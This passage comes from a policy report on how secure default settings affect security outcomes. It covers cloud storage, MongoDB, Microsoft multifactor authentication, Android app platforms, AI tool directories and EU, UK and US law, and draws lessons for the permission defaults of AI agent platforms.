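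| | September 2022 | 2023 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 buckets open to the public | 2% | 1.5% | 1.48% |
| S3 buckets covered by a public-access block | Not given | 73% | 79% |
| Storage containers open to the public on Azure, Microsoft's cloud | Not given | 5% | 2.6% |

These are before-and-after counts with no comparison group, and only the 2022 figure clearly predates the change. Datadog's *State of AWS Security* (2022) covered about 600 organisations and judged buckets by their policies and access lists, while its *State of Cloud Security* (2024) covered thousands and counted buckets that were "effectively public". Part of the fall from 2% to 1.5% may therefore reflect a different way of counting.

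Datadog credits the wider use of blocks partly to the new default and partly to greater awareness. But between 2023 and 2024, coverage rose by six percentage points while the share of public buckets barely changed. The new blocks probably mostly covered buckets that would have stayed private anyway, and the remaining public buckets were either old or public on purpose. Nearly one in ten public storage buckets contained sensitive data, according to CIO Dive's report on scans by the security company Tenable. A count of all public buckets is therefore a poor measure of harm. The number of new buckets that expose sensitive data by accident would be a better one, but Datadog doesn't report it.

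The share of Azure storage open to the public roughly halved in a year. Microsoft began blocking public access on new storage accounts by default in November 2023, and Datadog considers this the likely cause. But this is also a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could have contributed to the drop.

AWS still holds customers responsible for access to their data. The S3 case shows that a supplier can do so and still make the customer's most damaging mistake harder to commit. Such changes can be slow, and this one came ten years after Rapid7's survey.

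### MongoDB

MongoDB is a database that many companies install on their own servers. If it accepts connections only on the network address called localhost, only programs on the same computer can reach it. According to MongoDB, whether this was the default used to depend on how the customer had obtained the software. From version 2.6 to 3.4, the official packages for Red Hat, Debian and related Linux systems accepted only local connections by default, but other builds did not have this limit.

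Older versions of MongoDB also didn't make the owner set an administrator password. Paganini (2017), in *MongoDB improves security amid new wave of ransom-attacks*, called this bad practice but not necessarily a serious risk inside a traditional data centre, where a firewall stood between the database and the internet. On a server with a public address and no firewall, the same settings let anyone access the database.

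Attackers exploited this around the start of 2017. They compromised more than 33,000 databases within weeks, according to SecurityWeek's *MongoDB Tightens Security Amid New Database Attacks*. They logged in, wiped the data and left a note demanding payment for a copy they claimed to have made. NYU warned its administrators that some victims had reportedly paid, but it noted no reports of anyone getting their data back.

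Before the default changed, protection depended on users following MongoDB's published security checklist. NYU told administrators to follow it and not to rely on the default settings. As in the shared responsibility model, the customer had to secure the configuration. But the argument for that model is weaker here, because a customer who installs MongoDB on its own server has no provider looking after the rest of the system. MongoDB contributes to that customer's security mainly through the software and its default settings.

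In November 2017 MongoDB's chief technology officer, Eliot Horowitz, told The Next Web (2017) that version 3.6 would accept only local connections unless the owner turned networking on. He said that for owners who left it off, "that entire method of doing ransomware goes away". In a post on MongoDB's site, Ottenheimer quotes him as saying that if a customer turns on networking without a password, "we can't help you at that point".

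Many customers have to turn networking on, because their application runs on a different machine from their database. Horowitz's remark implies that they could still do so without setting a password. The new default therefore gives the most protection to people who never needed outside connections, such as a developer who tries out the database on a rented server and forgets about it. Everyone else has to think about exposure when they turn networking on. A stricter design would refuse outside connections until the customer sets a password.

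Horowitz's prediction follows from how the setting works, but no published measurement seems to test it. The figure of 33,000 is a count of victims, not exposed databases, so it can't serve as a baseline. A useful study would compare how often installations of versions 3.4 and 3.6 accept outside connections without a password.

### Microsoft's security defaults

Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code on the user's phone. Microsoft began requiring it for consumer accounts in 2013 but left the decision to its business customers, whose administrators set the security rules for their own organisations' accounts. Microsoft said in a November 2023 announcement that progress was slower with businesses because "we weren't in control of account policies".

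Microsoft first tried persuasion and then removed the price. Neither did much, as its own figures for business users show.

| Period | What Microsoft did | Monthly active users with a second factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Promoted it and sold it as an extra | 0.7% |
| 2018 to 2019 | Made it free for every customer | 1.8% |
| From late 2019 | Turned it on by default for new tenants | Over 25% |
| By November 2023 | Extended the default to existing tenants | Just over 37% |

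These are before-and-after counts, and Microsoft acknowledges that the move to remote work during the pandemic contributed to the rise above 25%. The early figures are also uncertain. *Introducing security defaults* (Weinert, 2020) gave about 9% as its most optimistic estimate of the share of business users who ever encountered a second factor. Weinert, then Microsoft's director of identity security, thought that small firms and individual developers just wanted to get email or a first application working as quickly as possible, and that "they won't configure security settings until they've been hacked".

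The new default, called security defaults, applies to tenants created from 22 October 2019, though Microsoft was still extending it to all new tenants in January 2020. All users must register a second factor. Administrators use it at every login, and other users when Microsoft judges it necessary, for instance on a new device. The default also blocks older login methods that don't support a second factor, because attackers could use them to get around the requirement. An organisation's administrator can turn the whole package off.

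More than 80% of new tenants keep the safeguard on, according to Microsoft. The effect of the default can be roughly estimated with the coverage formula given earlier, in which *o* is the share that switches a safeguard off and *i* is the share that switches it on unprompted. If *o* is no more than 20% and *i* is between 2% and 9%, changing the default moves coverage by at least 71 to 78 percentage points. This estimate mixes units, because Microsoft counts tenants for *o* and users for *i*. It may also overstate how many organisations go without protection. In 2020, most of those that opted out did so to use Conditional Access, a paid feature that lets administrators write their own login rules, including rules that require a second factor.

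Microsoft also reports 80% fewer compromises among tenants with security defaults. This figure compares groups, so it is stronger evidence than a before-and-after count, but Microsoft has described the comparison group in two ways. In May 2022, *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (Weinert, 2022) compared tenants that had security defaults with "the overall tenant population". The November 2023 announcement compared them with tenants that did not have security defaults.

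Neither comparison was randomised, and the groups differ in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Tenants with security defaults are often small, so they may have fewer accounts to attack, and Microsoft doesn't say whether it adjusted for size. When Microsoft extended the default to existing customers, it started with those that weren't using the older, riskier login methods. Both differences would exaggerate the benefit. But small organisations often have no security staff, and the group without security defaults includes large companies with their own strict rules, which would make the benefit look smaller than it is.

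There is better evidence for the second factor itself. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), all at Microsoft, studied business accounts that showed suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample of logins to identify which accounts attackers had taken over. From these results, the researchers estimated that attackers had compromised 1.0071% of all accounts without a second factor and 0.0079% of those with one, a reduction of 99.22%. This comparison also lacked random assignment, and organisations that require a second factor probably take other precautions too.

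A smaller part of the study partly avoids this problem. Meyer and colleagues started from 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords and found 7,861 that had a second factor and that attackers had tried to enter with the leaked password. The second factor stopped 98.6% of those attacks. The organisation's other habits matter less here because the attacker already had the password.

Microsoft's experience is the hardest of the three to reconcile with a strict reading of shared responsibility. Customers had the authority to protect their accounts, a free tool for doing so and years of advice, but almost none of them used the tool. When Microsoft turned it on, most left it on, which suggests that inattention, more than disagreement, had kept them from using it.

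### New customers and old installations

A supplier that tightens a default has to decide what to do about existing customers, whose current settings may be an oversight or something their business depends on. The three suppliers handled this differently.

| | What happens to an existing installation | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3 | It keeps its old setting | The customer, by turning on a block |
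| MongoDB | It gets the new default on upgrading to 3.6, if the owner never set an address | The customer, by upgrading |
| Microsoft | Microsoft turns the new default on after a warning | The customer, but only to refuse |

AWS stores the public-access setting with each bucket, so changing the default for new buckets doesn't affect old ones. This avoids breaking websites that rely on public buckets, but it also leaves buckets that were made public by mistake exposed. AWS lets customers block public access across a whole account or organisation, including old buckets, but they have to turn the block on. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025), written for Datadog, reported that the use of such blocks was levelling off, that buckets from before April 2023 remained outside the default, and that publicly accessible storage was still leaking medical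 and financial records.

The gap between old and new is easiest to see in another AWS product, EC2, which rents out virtual servers. Programs on these servers get their credentials from an internal service, and in 2019 AWS released a second version of it that is much harder for attackers to exploit. Servers continued to accept the old version unless customers chose to require the new one. Three years later, Datadog found that 93% of servers still accepted the old version. AWS then made the new version the default in some of its ready-made server images. In September 2024, 42% of servers launched in the previous two weeks required it, compared with 10% of those more than a year old.

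This compares new and old servers at a single moment, so a general rise in awareness over time can't explain the difference as easily. It still isn't an experiment, because teams that launch new servers may also be more careful. Datadog also found that 70% of servers had used only the newer version in the preceding two weeks, but only 32% required it. Many owners could have required the newer version without breaking anything but hadn't done so.

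Microsoft did the most to change defaults for existing customers. In May 2022 it began extending security defaults to older tenants, starting with those that appeared not to have made a decision, such as organisations that had never changed a security setting. Administrators got an email and then a prompt at login, and they could postpone the change for up to 14 days or refuse it. More than 94% of these tenants kept the defaults on. They were the customers least likely to object, so the figure would probably be lower across all tenants.

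Microsoft could do this because it runs the login service. The owners of mobile platforms are in a similar position, but MongoDB had no such control over software on its customers' machines. Microsoft has also continued to tighten the rules. Users originally had 14 days to register a second factor, which left their accounts exposed. Gupta, a Microsoft product manager, announced that the company would remove this grace period for new tenants from 2 December 2024 and for existing ones from January 2025. According to Microsoft, a second factor is now mandatory for all Azure users rather than a default.

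A lab that runs a hosted agent service faces the same choice. If it tightens a default only for new agents, the benefit grows only as fast as customers replace their old ones. For example, if half of all agents are new after two years and the old ones never change, a default that would eventually move coverage by 55 points will have moved it by about 27.

### What carries over to agents

The people who kept the default settings in these cases were administrators and developers, so the cases are closer to agent development than the consumer studies behind most research on defaults. For example, when a customer creates a resource in Azure's Foundry service, which provides access to AI models, Microsoft by default generates access keys that don't expire. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that 97% of organisations on Azure leave this unchanged, even though long-lived keys are among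 the most common causes of cloud breaches. Professional software developers evidently keep insecure defaults too, at least when the setting doesn't interfere with their work.

AWS changed the default in its console in 2018 but not in its API until 2023. The delay left out developers who automated their work and so could repeat one mistake across many buckets. The network default for Anthropic's hosted agents closely resembles this split, since it is closed in the web interface but open through the API. Agent platforms could also adopt S3's two-step override by requiring a separate permission before anyone turns off confirmation for a destructive tool, so that pasting one line from a quickstart would no longer be enough.

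Logging is a partial exception to the power of defaults. Amazon's managed version of Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, has audit logs off by default. In 2024 Datadog found that just over a quarter of its customers' clusters on this service lacked the logs, so customers had turned them on for most clusters. But Datadog's customers pay for a monitoring product, so they probably care much more about logs than the average developer does.

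The largest difference is that a storage bucket can be made safe and remain useful. A private bucket still stores and returns its owner's files, and AWS believes that most applications never need a public one. Signing in with a second factor takes a user a few extra seconds, usually on a new device. An agent that can't run commands, open files or contact other systems is safe but useless, and one that has to ask before each step may interrupt its user dozens of times in an afternoon. Developers would have a much stronger reason to turn such a default off than Microsoft's customers had, so the 80% and 94% who kept security defaults on are a poor guide to how many developers would keep confirmation prompts.

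It is also harder to tell whether an agent is safe than whether a storage bucket is. Anyone can check whether a bucket is public, and making it private shuts out every stranger at once. Whether an agent's email tool does harm depends on the message, and prompt injection works through tools the agent is supposed to have.

Some agent settings are more like storage buckets than others, because a strict default doesn't disrupt normal use. An agent that summarises documents in its own workspace loses nothing if its network is closed, and a local MCP server can reject requests meant for another site without affecting its normal users. For settings like these, the cloud record gives good reason to expect a strict default to last. It is less obvious how often an agent should ask for confirmation, so a platform would have to find out which prompts customers will tolerate. In 2023, Microsoft ran a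 new set of login rules in report-only mode for 90 days before enforcing them, which recorded what each rule would have done without blocking anyone. A lab could do the same with a stricter permission policy and show each customer which of last month's tool calls would have stopped for approval.

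## What app stores and mobile kits show about developers and defaults

Google and Apple can change other companies' products in more ways than the cloud suppliers could. They can set a default in their development tools, which a developer may override. They can build a requirement into the phone's operating system, so that an app can't read the user's location until the user agrees. They can also refuse to list an app in their stores. An AI lab can set defaults for everyone who builds on its models, but it can refuse far fewer products.

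### Developers who keep an advertising network's settings

Many free apps earn money through an advertising network, which pays the developer for ad space and supplies an SDK that displays the ads. This resembles building on an agent platform, because the developer configures another company's software and the configuration affects the app's users.

Mhaidli, Zou and Schaub (2019), in *We Can't Live Without Them!*, surveyed 49 app developers and interviewed ten, nine of whom had also taken the survey. Most worked alone or in small firms. Eight of the ten interviewees kept their ad networks' default settings. Nine showed targeted ads, which rely on data about the user. These were the default at all five networks the researchers examined, and four interviewees had never looked into the alternative.

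Permission requests are better evidence of inertia than the choice to keep targeted ads, since several interviewees thought these ads paid better or annoyed users less. An app that asks for extra permissions, such as precise location, gives the network more data for targeting, which should in theory raise the developer's income. Nine of the ten said they requested only the network's default permissions or the bare minimum. These developers apparently kept a default even when changing it might have earned them more, and here the default protected users.

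Ten interviews are too few to give a reliable rate, and larger firms may behave differently. One interviewee, who ran a larger company, randomly assigned users to different ad networks and compared the results.

Developers and ad networks also disagree about who is responsible for harm. In the survey, 22 developers held the ad network completely responsible for removing bad ads, and only two held app developers responsible. Tahaei and Vaniea (2021), in *Developers Are Responsible*, reviewed the guidance of four popular networks with a senior Android developer and found that it instead left privacy decisions to the developer. If each side expects the other to choose the setting, the default is likely to stay.

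### What a setting's wording can do

A platform can influence developers without preselecting anything. In *Deciding on Personalized Ads*, Tahaei, Frik and Vaniea (2021) asked 400 people with app development experience to set up ads for two imaginary apps, a game and a personal finance tool. Each participant had to choose between personalised and non-personalised ads. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of six descriptions of that choice.

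| What the description emphasised | Chose non-personalised ads |
|---|---|
| Higher or lower revenue | 25% |
| Nothing (neutral wording) | 31% |
| A label that the app's users would see | 39% |
| Revenue for one option, privacy for the other | 45% |
| Limits on data processing | 51% |
| Higher or lower user privacy | 69% |

Only the last two rows differ significantly from the neutral wording. With the privacy wording, the share of participants who chose non-personalised ads rose from 31% to 69%, a little more than double. The abstract describes these participants as 11.06 times more likely to make that choice, but that figure is an odds ratio from a statistical model.

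The random assignment makes this stronger evidence about cause than the interviews, but the apps were hypothetical and nobody lost income by choosing privacy. When the description presented a trade-off between privacy and revenue, the increase was smaller and could have been due to chance. For the finance app, 57% of participants chose personalised ads, the same share as for the game. They don't seem to have adjusted much for the sensitivity of the data unless the wording raised the subject.

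Agent kits vary in how plainly they name their permissive settings. Anthropic's `bypassPermissions` makes the loss of protection obvious, whereas Docker's `autonomous` sounds like a feature. Without changing any defaults, a lab could test whether a more explicit name leads fewer developers to choose such a mode.

### Android's block on unencrypted traffic

Apps that contact a server over HTTP send their data unencrypted, so someone on the same Wi-Fi network may be able to read it. HTTPS encrypts the connection using a protocol called TLS. Google's *An Update on Android TLS Adoption* (Bonné and Brubaker, 2019) describes a configuration file for an app's network security, which Android 7 introduced in 2016. From August 2018, Android 9 blocked HTTP by default in apps built for that version. Developers could still allow it for the whole app or for particular sites.

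In *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android*, Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues (2020) examined 1,335,322 free Google Play apps updated since August 2016. They found that 88.87% of the apps with custom settings in the new file had weakened Android's defaults. Only 99,212 apps (7%) had custom settings, and developers who were content with the defaults had little reason to write a file, so the finding doesn't mean that nearly nine in ten developers rejected the safeguard. Use of the file also rose sharply after Android 9 came out, which suggests that many developers adopted it to escape the new block.

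An older switch in the app's manifest (the file that describes an app to Android) also allows HTTP, but only if the app has no network security file. Oltrogge and colleagues report the two methods separately. Some apps that set the switch also had a file, so combining the counts gives a range rather than an exact total.

| Apps built for Android 9 or later | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 565,910 | 100% |
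| Allowed HTTP in the network security file | 84,060 | 15% |
| Allowed HTTP through the older switch alone | 155,605 to 174,369 | 27% to 31% |
| Kept the block | 307,481 to 326,245 | 54% to 58% |

These figures give rough values for the coverage formula given earlier. The share of developers who switched the safeguard off, *o*, was 42% to 46%. Of the 769,412 apps built for earlier versions, which allowed HTTP by default, at most 0.3% (*i*) blocked it everywhere or for particular sites. Changing the default therefore raised coverage by about 54 to 58 percentage points. This estimate comes from comparing two groups of apps, not from an experiment, and developers who update their apps for a new version of Android may be more careful in general.

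The default had a large effect, but developers overrode it at a far higher rate than new Microsoft tenants turned off security defaults, which fewer than 20% did. A likely reason is that blocking HTTP connections could stop an app from working. If the app needed a server that offered only HTTP, its developer had to fix the server, find another or allow the connection.

Some overrides were unnecessary. Oltrogge and colleagues found valid HTTPS connections for 8,935 apps whose developers had allowed HTTP for particular sites. Other overrides were copied. The documentation for MoPub, an advertising SDK, included a configuration that allowed HTTP everywhere except on example.com, a placeholder address. The researchers found this configuration in 1,609 apps, with the placeholder unchanged. Few developers would have written a rule for example.com themselves, so its presence is good evidence of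 copying.

In December 2019, 80% of Android apps encrypted their traffic by default, as did 90% of those built for Android 9 or later, according to Google figures reported in SecurityWeek's *Google*. That 90% is far higher than the 54% to 58% in the table. Google may have defined encryption by default differently or counted a different set of apps. The researchers' sample also includes apps that hadn't been updated for years, but that explains less of the gap among apps built for Android 9.

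An app may also allow HTTP without using it. Some exceptions covered only connections within the phone, which are harmless. To see what apps sent, the researchers ran 40 that allowed HTTP. Of the 20 picked at random, 13 sent user data over it, mostly for advertising, tracking and debugging, though two sent usernames and passwords. Of the 20 chosen because they probably handled sensitive data, 11 used HTTP, and all 11 sent login details over it.

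A developer may also lose a protection because of someone else's code. Apps contain many third-party libraries, and *Racing for TLS Certificate Validation* (2024) describes a widespread practice in which code replaces Android's standard check of a server's identity with a faulty check or none. The replacement applies to every TLS connection the app makes. Similarly, a library that changes a global permission setting could affect an entire agent product.

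### Old versions and the power to refuse an app

Every Android app declares a target version, and Android applies that version's rules to it so that old apps keep working on new phones. A developer can therefore avoid a new restriction by declaring an old version. Android 9 introduced a default block on unencrypted HTTP, but only 42% of the apps that Oltrogge and colleagues collected up to March 2020 targeted that version or later, so the block didn't apply to the rest.

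Permissions had the same problem. Before Android 6, released in October 2015, users had to accept all of an app's permissions when they installed it. Android 6 introduced run-time permissions, which let users refuse access to contacts or location while using the app. But apps that targeted older versions could still require users to accept everything at installation. In December 2017, Google (2017) announced that Google Play would require new apps to target Android 8 from August 2018, and updates to existing apps to do so from November 2018. The August deadline came almost three years after the release of Android 6.

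Cunningham (2019) reports in *Expanding target API level requirements in 2019* that more than 150,000 apps added run-time permissions during 2018. Some would have done so anyway, and Google doesn't say how many apps remained without them. The target API level requirement affected even developers who would never have opened a settings page, because they couldn't publish an update until they complied, but apps that nobody updated could stay as they were.

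Google (2019) reported that more than 95% of the spyware it detected outside its store deliberately targeted a version older than Android 6 to avoid run-time permissions. It also reported that major Chinese app stores, including those of Huawei, Xiaomi and Tencent, would require apps to target Android 8 in 2019. A platform's requirement can therefore spread to stores the platform doesn't run, although those stores may have had their own reasons for adopting it.

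Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. Before then, an app could read the phone's advertising identifier unless the user had found the setting that limited this. The operating system now withholds the identifier by default until the user agrees. Apple can't as easily stop an app from recognising a phone by a combination of its characteristics, so it has to rely on its store rules for that.

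Apple also sells advertising, and it gave its own personalised ads a different prompt, with more positive wording and a more prominent accept button. Given how much wording affected developers in the 2021 experiment, this could be a commercial advantage. AI labs that sell their own agents face the same conflict of interest when they decide how prominently a competitor's tool must warn its users.

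A store also has to detect violations before it can refuse an app. In 2016 and 2017 Google announced that Google Play would block apps whose code didn't properly check a server's identity. Oltrogge and colleagues tested this by trying to publish vulnerable apps, and Google Play caught only the simplest cases. They then scanned 15,000 current apps and found vulnerable checking code in 5,511 (37%). Such a scan can flag code that an app never runs, but the publishing test doesn't have that weakness. Google could enforce the target version far more reliably, because every app declares it as a number.

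### What OpenAI and Anthropic require of listed tools

OpenAI and Anthropic both run directories of tools that users can add to ChatGPT or Claude. OpenAI began accepting submissions on 17 December 2025 (OpenAI, *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). Many listed tools connect through MCP, so they can carry the read-only and destructive labels that Codex relies on. The most common use of these labels is to prompt for confirmation, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

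MCP makes the labels optional, but the directories require them. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require every tool to have an explicit true or false value for three labels: whether the tool only reads, whether it can do something destructive or irreversible, and whether it deals with public or open-ended destinations. Any listed tool that reaches Codex therefore has these labels, but tools on a server that a user adds privately may not.

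| | OpenAI's directory | Anthropic's directory |
|---|---|---|
| Required labels | Read-only, destructive and open-world, each true or false | A title, plus read-only or destructive as applicable |
| Broad tools | Each operation needs its own tool | Reading and writing need separate tools |
| Before listing | Automated checks, then a review team | Automated scan, then a "Community" listing by default |
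| After listing | Daily scans; new tools wait for approval | Ongoing reviews; developers can change their tools |
| Money transfers | Not allowed | Not allowed without written permission |
| Confirmation | Labels don't replace it for irreversible operations | Depends on the user's, organisation's and conversation's settings |

Both directories restrict broad tools because a single label can't describe them. Anthropic rejects a general `api_request` tool that can both fetch and delete records, even if the description explains which uses are safe. Once a developer splits it into two tools, a client can run the fetching tool freely and ask the user before running the deleting one.

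Neither directory requires a person to approve every destructive call. Anthropic tells developers that destructive tools "can require" confirmation, depending on settings the developer doesn't control. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Plugins* still required "friction" for destructive actions, such as a confirmation, and a written justification for each label. By October, OpenAI had dropped the justification requirement. It now says that labels don't replace human confirmation for irreversible operations, but doesn't specify whether the tool or ChatGPT must request that confirmation.

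By default, Claude asks the user before a tool with its own interface opens an outside web page. Anthropic lets developers avoid this prompt by declaring the addresses they want to open, but they must own those addresses, and reviewers remove any they don't. Developers can therefore override the default only in cases Anthropic considers safe.

Requiring labels is easier than verifying them. According to an April 2026 Anthropic help page, missing labels accounted for 30% of rejections from the company's directory, which suggests that many developers overlook a field even when a published rule requires it. The submission portal now flags missing labels in advance. OpenAI also checks for incorrect labels. In a forum post titled *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer quotes feedback that one or more labels did not appear to match what the tool did.

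OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes a fuller check than Anthropic's default one. For a plugin that connects through MCP, the developer must supply a video demonstration, five test cases that should work, and three that the plugin should decline. After publication, OpenAI scans the server daily and keeps new tools unavailable until they pass. These scans compare tool definitions, so they might miss a change in what a tool does if its description stays the same.

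Anthropic's reviewers test every tool only in connectors that receive the "Verified" label, and Anthropic says even this label "isn't a security audit". Once a user connects a Community connector, its tools have the same capabilities as those in a Verified one.

### Products that never enter a directory

The directories cover tools that other companies plug into ChatGPT, Codex or Claude, but not agents that companies build on GPT or Claude and sell under their own names. HubSpot, for instance, can offer its customers an agent that uses an OpenAI model without listing it in OpenAI's directory. Even inside ChatGPT, OpenAI directs developers with a private or workspace-only server to a custom connection, which bypasses the directory.

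Both labs require listed tools to comply with their usage policies. Such policies can also apply to a lab's API customers, but they mostly concern what people do with a model. Unlike app stores, they don't require a new agent to pass review before people can use it.

A lab has more control over a hosted service because it runs the software. Anthropic's October limit on page fetching, for example, applied to every developer on the service. That limit is closer to a rule in a phone's operating system than to a default in an SDK.

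Labs could also adopt Google's use of target versions. Anthropic already puts a date in the name of its standard toolset, so it could attach a stricter permission policy to a new version and announce when the old one would stop working. Developers would have time to adapt, and those who never look at their settings would eventually have to switch to the new version. The Android figures suggest that many developers would then override the new policy if it interfered with their product.

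This wouldn't work for an open-source framework such as LangGraph or CrewAI. Its maintainers can publish a safer version, but developers can keep using the old version or edit the new one, and the maintainers have no store where they could reject the resulting agents.

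## What the law asks of a company that ships a default

AI platforms can't refuse most of the products that other companies build on their models, but they may have legal duties regarding the default settings they supply. No EU, UK or US federal law specifies whether an agent kit must request approval before it runs a tool. But several laws regulate other defaults, and liability law determines who pays when a setting contributes to an accident.

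### Three laws that name defaults

| | EU Cyber Resilience Act | GDPR, Article 25 | UK ban on universal default passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Mainly manufacturers, also importers and distributors | Controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data | Manufacturers, importers and distributors of connected consumer devices |
| Commercial SDK | Covered | Not directly | Not covered |
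| Hosted agent service | Covered only as the remote part of a covered product | Covered where the platform is itself a controller | Not covered |
| Open-source library | Covered if supplied commercially | Not directly | Not covered |
| Applies from | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for the rest | 25 May 2018 | 29 April 2024 |

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) has the broadest rule, which requires manufacturers to ship products "with a secure by default configuration" (quoted in Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements*, 2025). A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise only for a tailor-made product, so a platform probably can't waive the requirement in the standard terms of an SDK it offers to everyone.

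According to the law firm CMS, the CRA covers any software or hardware product together with its remote data processing. It also covers components that suppliers market separately, including SDKs. A hosted agent that customers reach only through a browser or an API generally falls outside it. If a company ships a coding agent for the terminal and also runs the servers the agent needs, the CRA covers both.

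A free SDK isn't automatically exempt from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which can treat free software as commercial if its supplier uses it to make money from other services. An SDK whose users pay for each model call seems to fit that description. A volunteer's library usually doesn't, but a manufacturer that builds the library into its own product must do due diligence on it. The European Commission published guidance on scope and open source on 27 July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The guidance is non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle these questions, according to the consultancy Thomas Murray.

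It is less clear that "secure by default" means an agent must ask before acting. The requirement concerns cybersecurity, and manufacturers apply it according to their own risk assessment. The old TypeScript SDK for MCP, which disabled DNS rebinding protection by default, would be a strong candidate for a breach if a company supplied it commercially after December 2027. When an agent deletes the wrong folder because it misunderstood its user, nobody has attacked it, but an attacker could cause the same deletion through prompt injection. A manufacturer could still decide to address that risk by closing the network or restricting credentials instead of adding a confirmation step.

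Article 25 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires controllers to process, by default, only the personal data they need for each purpose. This limits how much data they collect, how long they keep it and who can see it. If a clinic uses an agent to answer patients' email, the clinic is normally the controller, while the agent's developer and the platform process data on its behalf. OpenAI's Agents SDK sends full traces to OpenAI unless the developer turns this off, so the clinic could be in breach because of a setting it has never seen. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, advises controllers to switch off any third-party software functions that have no legal basis.

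The GDPR encourages software producers to design for data protection but does not require them to. A platform that uses the data for its own purposes has the full duty to do so. A controller may hire only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, so a clinic acting as a controller can press its suppliers for a safer default, though a small clinic has little bargaining power against a large AI lab.

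The UK rule is the narrowest and the easiest to check. It requires a connected consumer device to have a password that is unique to the device or chosen by its user. The rule doesn't cover stand-alone software, so an SDK, a hosted agent or an open-source library could each ship with the same default password for every user.

### The EU AI Act and its new timetable

The AI Act's strictest operating rules apply to high-risk systems, such as many used in recruitment, education, credit scoring and access to public benefits. A general coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it can run commands, and neither is an agent that tidies a sales database.

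These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The law firm Cooley says the amendments have been in force since 27 July 2026. The dates below for high-risk systems come from another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026).

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Give firms that build on a general-purpose model information about it | Model provider | 2 August 2025 |
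| Design a high-risk system for human oversight and automatic logging | Provider of the system | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 if it is part of a product under EU safety law |
| Assign trained people to oversee a high-risk system | Deployer (the organisation using it) | Same dates |
| Agree in writing what a supplier must provide for a high-risk system | Provider and supplier | Same dates |

A high-risk system already on the market when the law's requirements take effect is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The law therefore mostly applies to new systems, just as Amazon's 2023 change to S3's defaults applied to new buckets.

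Under the Act's human oversight requirement, the people in charge of a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A prompt could therefore fail the requirement if reviewers approve it without reading it. The Act doesn't require a prompt before every tool call, so an agent that runs without prompts might still comply with the oversight requirement if a competent person can watch and interrupt it.

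The duty that already applies to labs concerns the model more than the SDK. A provider of a general-purpose model must explain the model's capabilities and limitations to firms that integrate it. The minimum required information includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy and the technical means of integration, such as instructions for use. It doesn't include approval settings, so a lab could provide everything on the list and never disclose that its SDK runs tools without asking for approval.

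Responsibility can also pass to a firm that builds on another company's agent. If the firm sells a general-purpose agent for ranking job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the main duties. The original supplier must then cooperate and share information, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A lab could therefore limit the help it owes the firm through its terms of use.

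The duty to make a written agreement has an exception for free, open-source tools, but not for general-purpose models. OpenAI publishes its Agents SDK under an open-source licence, so a firm building a high-risk agent on it could probably demand an agreement about the model but not the SDK, which contains the confirmation default.

### Legal duties to keep logs

High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Claude Code keeps local transcripts for 30 days by default, so they would not be enough as the only log of such a system.

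The Act doesn't generally require the log to record who approved an action. But for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera to a database, the log must identify the people who verified a match. A log like Anthropic's, whose approval event doesn't identify the approver, would need an extra field for that use.

Where a covered product's risk assessment makes it relevant, the CRA requires the product to record security-related activity, such as access to data or changes to it, and to let the user opt out. In effect, logging is on by default, though recording the action without the content may be enough. In the United States, the security rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires clinics and their contractors to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. The rule doesn't specifically require an agent trace, but a clinic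 would struggle to show compliance without a record of what its agent did.

The GDPR's Article 25 and its limits on storage still apply to personal data in logs, so a controller needs a reason for recording each kind of content and a date for deleting it.

### Liability for a component

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that suppliers place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. National laws based on a 1985 directive still govern earlier products. The new directive explicitly treats software, including cloud software, as a product. It excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that uses such software in a commercial product can be liable for the result.

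A claimant must prove that a defective product caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The maker of a component is also liable if a defect in the component made the whole product defective. It has a defence if that defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions the product's manufacturer gave it.

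Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a company that loses its sales records can't. The directive covers only some kinds of loss, including injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the destruction of data that isn't used for professional purposes.

US product liability is mostly state law. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary that many courts consult, a component supplier is liable in two situations. Either the component was defective and caused the harm, or the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into a product, and the integration made that product defective and caused the harm. Publishing a general-purpose SDK is unlikely to count as substantial participation, but sending engineers to help a customer configure its agent might.

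Courts have not settled whether software is a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed. The ruling did not decide whether the chatbot was defective.

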